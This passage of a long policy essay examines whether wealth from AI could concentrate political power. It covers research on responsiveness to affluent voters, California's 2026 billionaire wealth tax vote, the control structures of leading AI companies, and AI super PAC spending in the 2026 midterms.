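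The same table can support the opposite reading. Half of the poor favor the policies in both middle rows, but the government adopts 55 percent of those the affluent like and 25 percent of those they dislike, which looks very much like influence by the affluent. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a version of this objection to Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026). He remarked that most people took roughly this point from Gilens's work, that policies the affluent prefer are more likely to be adopted.

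Enns replied that it makes little sense to explain the advantage as a response to affluent opinion. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The proposal counts as one that the affluent liked more, but passing it would have gone against what most of them wanted. Enns suspects that something else helps such policies pass, possibly business lobbies, politicians' own views or the very rich.

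Enns does not claim to have shown that the government responds to everyone equally. In further simulations, his corrected method attributed influence to both groups even when he had given all of it to one. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whether one has more influence than the other. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy at least as well as interest groups' positions did. This is evidence that public opinion matters, but it cannot show whose opinion within the public counts most.

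### Unequal responsiveness in northern Europe

Researchers in Germany, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands have found that policy follows the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of the poor. Campaigns in these countries are cheap by American standards, and parties rely much more on public subsidies and members' dues, which suggests that private campaign money may not be the main reason governments favor the affluent. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied Germany in *Not Just Money* (2021), and Wouter Schakel, Ruben Mathisen and Mikael Persson did similar work on the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, respectively. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, notes that European studies reach a similar conclusion to American ones.

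Campaign donations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Poorer citizens vote less in most of these countries, so politicians have less to fear from them. Legislators also come overwhelmingly from the educated middle class, and they may favor the views of people like themselves even without donations. In Germany, more than four-fifths of Bundestag members have been to university. Structural power could also play a part, since every government needs investment. Limits on donations would not change any of this, but they might still matter in the United States, where donations are much larger.

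The European findings also depend partly on the methods that Enns criticizes. Schakel and Mathisen, like Gilens, analyzed policies on which income groups differed, so their results may contain the same error and do not independently confirm the American ones. The size of the bias is also uncertain. Persson and Anders Sundell titled their comparison of many countries *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024).

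### What very wealthy Americans want

Ordinary polls include too few millionaires to study, and the millionaires they do reach may be unusual. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright therefore surveyed wealthy people directly for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). In 2011 they interviewed 83 people in the Chicago area with a median wealth of $7.5 million, and compared their answers with those of the general public.

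| Statement | Wealthy who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Government should spend whatever is necessary to give all children really good public schools | 35% | 87% |
| The minimum wage should keep families with a full-time worker out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| Government should see to it that everyone who wants a job can find one | 19% | 68% |
| Government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich | 17% | 52% |
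| Government should reduce income differences | 13% | 46% |

A sample of 83 has a margin of error of about 11 points, but most of these gaps are more than three times as large. They are also much larger than the typical gap between the middle and the 90th percentile, which supports Enns's view that one group cannot be used as a proxy for the other. According to HuffPost, Page and Cari Lynn Hennessy found that the richest 4 percent were much more socially liberal than the average American but more economically conservative.

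The wealthy respondents were also very active in politics. About two-thirds had given money to a campaign or political cause in the past year, and nearly half had recently contacted a member of Congress or a congressional office. Poor Americans are far less active. Hines reports in *By Almost Every Metric, the Wealthy Engage Much More in American Politics* that the poorest voted 30 percent less than the richest in 2008.

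In a 2017 survey of more than 600 technology founders and executives, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra found that most were Democrats who supported higher taxes on the rich and more social spending, but opposed government regulation of business, especially of how companies treat workers. Technology leaders' party loyalties may have changed since then, but the survey shows that a wealthy group can accept redistribution while resisting public control of its companies. If people with these views led a democracy, ordinary citizens might be financially comfortable and still have little say over how companies develop and use AI.

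These surveys show that the very rich want different policies and have good access to politicians, but they do not show how often the rich succeed. Measuring that would require the views of the very rich on hundreds of policies over many years, which nobody has collected.

The evidence for step 3 has another gap. The argument about AI requires influence to grow as fortunes grow, but most of these studies compare groups at one level of inequality. In *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, York (2017) objects that there is no evidence that the rich have more political influence when inequality is higher. The objection is fair, though the evidence is weak partly because this is hard to measure. If the influence of the rich has a limit, perhaps because voters notice and react, a tenfold increase in their wealth might change policy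 very little.

### Income inequality and democratic erosion

Inequality could also damage democracy through popular discontent, the second route Bell and Korinek describe. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes tested for such a link in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025).

Rau and Stokes compared democracies around the world, year by year, to see which features of a country predicted the start of democratic erosion. In democratic erosion, an elected president or prime minister gradually weakens the courts, the press, the election authorities or other limits on executive power. Unlike in a coup, the government usually keeps holding elections. The comparison took account of other likely influences, including national income and the age of the democracy.

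Income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, and the result held up across different measures and statistical models. National wealth seemed to give some protection, but rich and long-established democracies were still vulnerable if they were very unequal. This matters for the United States because older research was more reassuring about rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had collapsed in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975.

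Democratic erosion is rare in any one year, so the yearly risk is small even when a strong predictor is present, but it adds up over time. If a hypothetical country has a 1 percent chance of erosion each year, its chance over 20 years is about 18 percent. If greater inequality doubled the yearly risk to 2 percent, the chance over 20 years would be about 33 percent, so the country would still be more likely than not to avoid erosion.

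High inequality is neither necessary nor sufficient for democratic erosion. Democracy eroded in Hungary and Poland even though incomes there were more equal than in the United States, while Costa Rica has remained a stable democracy with very unequal incomes.

Rau and Stokes could not assign inequality to countries at random, so their study cannot prove that inequality causes democratic erosion. Unequal countries often also have weak courts, corruption or deep ethnic divisions, and no set of controls captures all of these. Because income inequality changes slowly, much of the evidence comes from differences between countries, and it is a weaker guide to what would happen if inequality rose quickly in one of them. Erosion could also increase inequality, for example when leaders weaken unions and courts. Rau and Stokes reduce this problem by looking at inequality before erosion begins, but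 a government can favor the rich for years before it openly attacks the courts.

They also mainly measure income, and wealth can follow a different pattern. Sweden has fairly equal incomes and very unequal wealth, and its democracy is among the most secure in the world. One possible reason is that voters react more to their own pay and security than to the size of other people's fortunes. If so, an AI boom that made a few owners vastly richer might provoke little discontent as long as most people's incomes kept up.

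People's beliefs about politics can also make them discontented, whether or not those beliefs are true. Enns worries that headlines about politicians ignoring average Americans have discouraged people from voting and helped anti-establishment candidates. Nobody has measured how much such headlines matter, but if citizens wrongly conclude that their votes are useless and stop voting, politicians have a reason to ignore them.

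## California's vote on a billionaire tax

Nobody has measured how often the very rich get the policies they want, but California's November 2026 election is one unusually clear case. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the net worth of about 200 billionaires, and billionaires paid for most of the campaign against it. Voters rejected the tax and approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. The donors got most of what they wanted, but so did a Democratic governor, several unions and a majority of voters.

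### The tax and the two measures against it

SEIU-UHW, a union of health care workers, proposed the tax. California lets citizens put laws and constitutional amendments on the ballot by petition. The union needed about 875,000 valid signatures. It filed more than 1.6 million, of which at least 980,438 were valid, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*. Emmanuel Saez, who estimates top wealth shares from tax returns, drafted the measure with three law professors.

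The union wanted to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut in 2025. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that favors more public spending, reported that the cuts could cause about 1.3 million people to lose coverage under Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for low-income people. Ninety percent of the new revenue would have gone to health care and the rest to education, food assistance and administration.

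The tax applied to a billionaire's whole fortune, except for real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, which were mostly exempt. Rates were lower for fortunes between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so someone worth $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5 percent, or about $26 million. Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Facebook, would have owed about $10 billion on a fortune of about $200 billion. Taxpayers could spread the payments over five years for an extra charge.

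To stop people from avoiding the tax by moving, the drafters applied it to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. The union had filed the measure 77 days before the cutoff, so billionaires had some time to leave. Courts have upheld many retroactive taxes, but the California Budget & Policy Center expected a legal challenge and did not predict who would win.

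Building a Better California, which Google co-founder Sergey Brin helped start, led the opposition and promoted two competing amendments. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programs funded by new special taxes and kept revenue from those taxes subject to the state's spending limit, which Proposition 40 bypassed. Proposition 42 banned new state taxes on personal property, including stocks and business interests, and most retroactive state taxes.

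Both amendments also contained a clause voiding any conflicting measure on the same ballot that received fewer yes votes, as the California Secretary of State's *Prop 42* summary explains for Proposition 42. Opponents could therefore have stopped the tax even if Proposition 40, which proposed it, had won a majority. For example, if both measures had passed, with 5.2 million yes votes for the tax and 5.4 million for Proposition 42, Proposition 42 could have canceled the tax.

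### The result and the money

The Associated Press projected on November 9 that the tax had lost. With about 60 percent of the votes counted, 44.4 percent were in favor, according to *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026). The final gap was probably smaller, because ballots counted later evidently favored the billionaires' side less. Proposition 42 had 54 percent at about the same stage, but it led by only 2.6 points with 96 percent counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). If the later ballots helped Proposition 40 as much as they hurt Proposition 42, the tax ended with about 47 percent.

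Proposition 41 lost too, as CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax* reports.

Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Building a Better California raised $333.1 million, most of it from billionaires, and Brin alone gave $102 million, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). The committee that SEIU-UHW sponsored had raised $31.4 million by August 2, the California Secretary of State (2026) reports. The opponents were also promoting two other measures, so the ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance on Proposition 40 itself. Billionaires put $159 million behind Proposition 42, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026).

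The $333 million was a small expense for the people who stood to pay the tax. California's billionaires own more than $2 trillion, so it was about 0.017 percent of their wealth, equivalent to $33 for a household worth $200,000. Supporters expected the tax to bring in $100 billion, about 300 times what the group raised. Billionaires could have spent many times as much and still saved money by defeating the tax.

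### The threat to leave

Besides the direct political power of campaign money, billionaires had structural power, because the state depends on their taxes and investment and they can move. *PROP 40*, from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center, reports that at least six publicly left California before the residency deadline, including Brin and his fellow Google founder Larry Page. It puts the combined wealth of the six at about $536 billion, close to 30 percent of what the state could have taxed. At 5 percent, they would have owed about $27 billion.

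Supporters replied that these people might still have owed the tax. Buying a house in Nevada does not automatically end a person's California tax residency, since the state also considers where the person lives day to day. Hoover points out that billionaires who were sure of winning a dispute over residency would have had little reason to spend heavily against the measure. But they may also have feared later wealth taxes or opposed this one on principle.

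| Estimate | Revenue from the tax | Later losses of income tax |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters | About $100 billion | Too small to outweigh the revenue for decades |
| Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026) | Tens of billions of dollars | Probably under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | About $40 billion | Large enough to leave the state $25 billion worse off |

The Legislative Analyst's Office is the state's nonpartisan budget adviser. The drafters assumed that avoidance would reduce the tax base by 10 percent, while Hoover assumed that many more billionaires had left or would successfully claim to have left.

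Hoover estimates a long-run loss because it treats each departure as permanent and adds up the present value of all the income tax California would lose in future years. A gain of $40 billion and a net loss of $25 billion imply lost income taxes worth about $65 billion today. That total depends heavily on the yearly loss. If the state lost $1 billion a year, growing by 2 percent annually, the total at a 5 percent interest rate would be about $33 billion, and the tax would still raise more than it lost. At the same growth and interest rates, a total of $65 billion would require a loss of almost $2 billion a year, about double the most that the Legislative Analyst's Office thought likely.

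By November, the early departures were also a poor reason to vote no. If Brin and Page had moved for good, California would lose their income taxes whatever voters decided. In weighing lost income taxes, voters should have counted only people who would leave because the tax passed or return because it failed.

Research on whether the rich move to avoid taxes is mixed. After California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, an extra 0.8 percent of the people who paid those rates left the state, about 535 out of nearly 67,000, according to a study by Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu cited by the California Budget & Policy Center. Wealth taxes seem to have larger effects. In Spain and Switzerland, where wealth tax rates differ by region, a difference of one percentage point changed the number of taxpayers by 8 to 10 percent.

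Multiplying that by five would suggest that 40 to 50 percent of billionaires would leave, but those are annual taxes. A single payment of 5 percent costs about as much as five years of a 1 percent tax, and someone who had already missed the residency deadline could not escape it by moving. Some of the people who reported moving in Spain had probably made false claims about which home was their main one. But a study of the *Forbes* 400 found that very rich Americans, especially older ones, do respond to state estate taxes. No state has taxed billionaires' wealth in this way, so all these comparisons are rough.

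The threat to leave worked partly through elected officials. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, became the tax's best-known opponent and argued that billionaires could avoid it by moving to another state. He might have believed this even if no billionaire had donated to him or lobbied him, which is how Lindblom thought structural power operates. Not every billionaire threatened to leave. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would have owed roughly $8 billion and said he was "perfectly fine with it".

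A national tax would be harder to escape than a state tax, because moving from San Francisco to Reno is much easier than giving up American citizenship. Newsom proposed a national tax on loans that billionaires take out against their assets. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, who supported Proposition 40, hoped it would lead to a national wealth tax.

The design of a local tax also affects how easily it can be avoided. In November 2020, about 65 percent of San Francisco voters approved an extra tax on companies whose top executive earns more than 100 times as much as their typical employee in the city. The tax applies to the company's business in San Francisco, so an executive cannot avoid it by moving to Nevada, but the company can reduce it by moving staff elsewhere.

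### Whether money decided the vote

Early research found that money could help defeat ballot measures but did much less to pass them. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) reached roughly this conclusion about business groups. But supporters tend to spend most when they expect to lose, so their money can look useless in these studies even when it wins votes. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser corrected for this in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), a study of California propositions from 1976 to 2004, and found that spending by both supporters and opponents had a substantial effect.

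Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton provided stronger evidence in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2015). In 2008, an Oregon group mailed its recommendations on ballot measures to voters in randomly chosen precincts. The mail changed how people voted. Because the precincts were chosen at random, differences in their wealth or politics could not explain the result. The results suggest that two measures would have passed if the group had not campaigned against them.

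None of this research measures the effect of the $333 million spent in California. The first mailing or television advertisement probably changes more minds than the fiftieth, so spending ten times as much does not have ten times the effect. But if the tax ended with about 47 percent, the opponents could have decided the result by moving just over 3 voters in 100 from yes to no. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) notes that the tax was popular early in the year and had fallen behind in polls before the election. This decline is consistent with a successful opposition campaign, but voters also often turn against ballot measures as they learn about the drawbacks.

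The case that money mattered is stronger for Proposition 42. Californians voted on it only because technology billionaires paid to put it on the ballot. It won so narrowly that a shift of fewer than 2 voters in 100 would have defeated it. Its campaign also presented it as a way to protect ordinary people's savings. In the official argument for it, supporters told voters to "protect your retirement and life savings from state taxes", although Proposition 40 applied only to billionaires and mostly exempted retirement accounts.

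But the same donors lost on Proposition 41. In 2022, the ride-hailing company Lyft supplied most of the campaign money for a tax on incomes above $2 million that would have paid for electric cars. Voters rejected it by 58 to 42 percent. Newsom campaigned against that tax too (Fortune, 2022).

### Other reasons the tax lost

Democrats and their usual allies were split. The Teamsters supported the tax, but the California Teachers Association, the building trades council, the California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates opposed it. Both candidates for governor, the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, also opposed it.

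Some of these groups opposed the tax for reasons unrelated to billionaires' money. Teachers wanted lasting funds for schools, and this tax would have provided money for only a few years. It also bypassed the rule that reserves a share of state revenue for education. Doctors stood to gain from more health spending but still called the measure flawed. Hoover calculated that two-thirds of the federal cuts would come after 2030, when the state would already have spent the money.

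Newsom's opposition is harder to separate from the power of the rich, because he feared they would leave California. Voters who followed his advice may have been responding indirectly to that threat, and so may voters who concluded on their own that the tax might cost the state money.

Walters sees the result as part of the state's long resistance to taxes. The best-known example is Proposition 13, which limited property taxes in 1978. Most initiatives also fail, whatever their subject. Of the 410 that have qualified for the ballot since 1911, 141 had become law before this election. But Californians have been quite willing to tax high incomes.

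| Year | Proposal | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | New tax on incomes above $400,000 for preschools | 39% |
| 2012 | Temporary increases in sales tax and high earners' income tax | 55% |
| 2016 | Extension of the 2012 income tax increase | 63% |
| 2022 | New tax on incomes above $2 million for electric cars and wildfire control | 42% |
| 2026 | Permanent version of the 2012 income tax increase | Nearly 59% in early returns |
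| 2026 | One-time tax on billionaires' wealth | 44% in early returns |

The 2026 vote on Proposition 3, an income tax measure, is the most useful comparison because the same people voted on it the same day. *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026) reports that the measure affects individuals who earn more than $360,000 a year and raises money for schools. Voters already knew how that tax worked and had seen the state's economy survive it, whereas experts disagreed about whether the wealth tax would raise any money in the long run. Many Californians seem to have objected to the wealth tax in particular, not to taxing the rich. Voters in Washington State also refused that day to repeal a new tax on household income above $1 million.

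The tax's history also counts against calling California an oligarchy. A health workers' union put the tax on the ballot even though billionaires and the governor opposed it, and they had to persuade millions of people to vote no. Rich donors thought the election mattered enough to spend $333 million on it, so it does not fit Jackson and Woolley's description of a façade of democracy, in which votes decide little.

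The union told Backus that it might try again in 2028. Proposition 42 stops the legislature from taxing wealth on its own, but voters could still allow such a tax by amending the constitution, as Proposition 40 would have done. Another attempt would need money for signatures and advertising. SEIU-UHW has that money because hospitals and clinics need its members' work, so a union like it would be much weaker if machines could do those jobs.

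## The AI companies, their owners and their political spending

Sergey Brin, who gave $102 million to the campaign against California's billionaire tax, is one of the two people who control Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX build most of the leading American AI systems. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, recently bought the AI developer xAI. If AI is already producing a small controlling class, these companies are the obvious place to look for it.

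Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. At all five companies, a few people can choose most of the board whatever other investors want.

| Company | Who can elect or remove most directors | Where that power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with ten votes each, which give them just over half of all votes |
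| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each, which give him about 60% of all votes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Shares with ten votes each, and a separate right to elect 51% of directors |
| OpenAI | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's right to appoint and replace the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | A special share that elects four of the seven directors |

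Fewer than thirty people hold these powers, even counting Anthropic's seven co-founders, who control the election of its other three directors. But controlling a company is different from controlling a government, and these people disagree about how governments should treat AI.

### One share, ten votes

An ordinary share carries one vote. A company with dual-class stock sells one-vote shares to the public while its founders keep shares with more votes, usually ten each. When SpaceX filed for its stock market listing in May 2026, Musk held 12.3 percent of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those percentages imply about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares, so a miniature SpaceX would look like this:

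| | Class A shares | Class B shares | All shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 12.3 | 80.5 | 92.8 (50%) | 817 (85%) |
| Everyone else | 87.7 | 5.5 | 93.2 (50%) | 143 (15%) |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 186 | 960 |

A founder can control a company while owning far less than half of it. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares and every other share carries one vote, that person can outvote everyone else with more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9 percent. Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). If his were the ten-vote shares, he would have about 60 percent of the votes.

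The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that the Class B shares also elect 51 percent of the directors in a separate vote, and will do so for as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026). Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Officials who oversee public pension funds pointed out that nobody can therefore fire Musk without his own vote (Fortune, 2026). In 2024 Musk had asked for about 25 percent of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which he called "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

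Founders defend dual-class stock as a way to plan for the long term without pressure from impatient investors. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites this finding and adds that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had dual-class stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. High returns benefit shareholders but do not settle whether one person should control a technology that affects everyone else.

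### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep final control away from investors. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it made that business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with shares worth about $130 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the foundation does, but the foundation appoints the directors. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents this structure as a way to keep the company's mission ahead of investors' interests.

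The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and many of them also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise. In 2026, for example, the foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a large bank, were joining both boards. But Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also joined the foundation's board that year. Elected officials have some power over OpenAI that they lack over Meta or SpaceX, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, and the foundation made commitments to them in return for their approval.

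OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that legal rights determine who controls a company. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back four days after his firing, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but the employees could threaten to leave, and that threat carried weight only because OpenAI needed their work. If AI systems could do most of the research, a future chief executive or board would have much less to fear from a staff revolt.

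Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before its listing, the company describes five kinds of common stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
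| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders cast their 50.1 percent as a block if most of them agree. Otherwise, it is divided in the same way as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg notes that this voting share is separate from the founders' financial stake, so a founder could give away 98 percent of his or her stock and still have a say over the controlling vote. The founders' voting share expires if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's never expires.

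Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which was empty when the company listed. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and fill vacancies themselves by majority vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

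On paper, the trust could assemble a board that fires the chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust has final authority, because the founders and employees acting together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees seem better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Before the listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that the agreement setting out the trust's rules was not public, so outsiders could not check how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

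The foundation and the trust both limit what investors can demand, which could matter a great deal if safety and profit conflict. A wise trustee may also use power better than a greedy shareholder would. But neither arrangement gives citizens a vote, and democratic control requires that the public can remove people who use power badly.

### What the stock market listings changed

SpaceX went public in 2026, making Musk the world's first trillionaire, as IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* had predicted it might. One trillion dollars is almost a quarter of the combined net worth of the poorer half of American households. Anthropic followed on November 19 at $83 a share, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Zinner reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale.

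Before a company lists on a stock exchange, mainly employees, venture capital firms and other large investors can own its shares. Afterward, anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and pension funds and index funds buy them on behalf of millions of savers. SpaceX offered small investors in Europe up to 55.6 million shares at no more than $162 each, or at most about $9 billion of stock, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026). People who bought shares can share in the profits from AI, which spreads ownership a little, though most American stock belongs to people who are already rich.

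Control of Anthropic barely changed. The company warns buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Even its biggest outside investors, Amazon with 14.6 percent and Google with 13.4 percent, have little formal say because none of their shares carry general votes. The seven companies that took part in the private sale, including Nvidia and Microsoft, received the same kind of stock. Zinner notes that many of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and that their contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as setting the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on their financing. There is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure the company.

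A stock market listing forces a company to reveal more. Much of what outsiders know about who controls SpaceX and Anthropic comes from documents that securities law required them to publish. A listing also makes fortunes easier to spend, because founders and employees can sell shares on any trading day. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, or about $139 billion in total. They have pledged to give away 80 percent and will choose what it funds, which could include vaccines, universities or a great deal of political advocacy.

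### Citizens United and super PACs

The Tillman Act of 1907 still bars American corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend independently to support or oppose a candidate. The majority treated such spending as speech and reasoned that money a candidate does not control cannot corrupt that candidate. The dissenters thought a politician can be just as grateful for an expensive advertising campaign as for a direct contribution.

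Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court held that because independent spending cannot corrupt anyone, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. That ruling created the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. A 1976 decision had already allowed rich individuals to buy their own advertisements without limit. Super PACs let them pool their money with that of other donors and corporations, and hire professionals to spend it.

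In the 2026 elections, a person could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A $25 million gift to a super PAC is about 7,000 times the $3,500 limit. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. The public also cannot always see where the money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

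### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The industry had barely appeared in campaign finance records a few years earlier. Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, favors light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the group was meant partly to punish state lawmakers who pushed for AI rules.

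Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network and barred it from spending that money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for the nonprofit's other work can free up its remaining funds for campaigns.

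Leading the Future and Public First each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so they could back friendly candidates in either party. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including more than $20 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety rules for the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

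Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future beat its most prominent target. The group had hoped to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat, but Lasher also supports regulation and campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost.

The networks were much more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The table combines results from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI’s $250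 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| General election race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
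| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

White counts only $4.1 million for Graham, but on either figure it was the industry's largest bet on a competitive general election.

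These results follow party more closely than AI money. Republicans lost every race in the table except Nebraska's, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A network that backs losing Republicans in a strong Democratic year has not necessarily wasted its money, since its candidates might have lost by more without it. White's headline total of $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races is also a poor guide to AI spending, because about $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio Senate race.

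However, there is better evidence that the industry's support had become a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day, Stan reports. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, found in *The AI Election* (2026) that Democrats and their allies ran advertisements attacking the industry in 136 federal and governors' races, at an estimated cost of $60 million. They had run two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group has an interest in presenting its cause as popular, but campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them.

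Other rich donors did badly too. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that a candidate Musk supported lost in Texas, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These losses don't show that money had stopped mattering, because California's billionaires won a tax vote on the same day. That vote had no party labels on the ballot, and one side had most of the money.

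### What campaign money can buy

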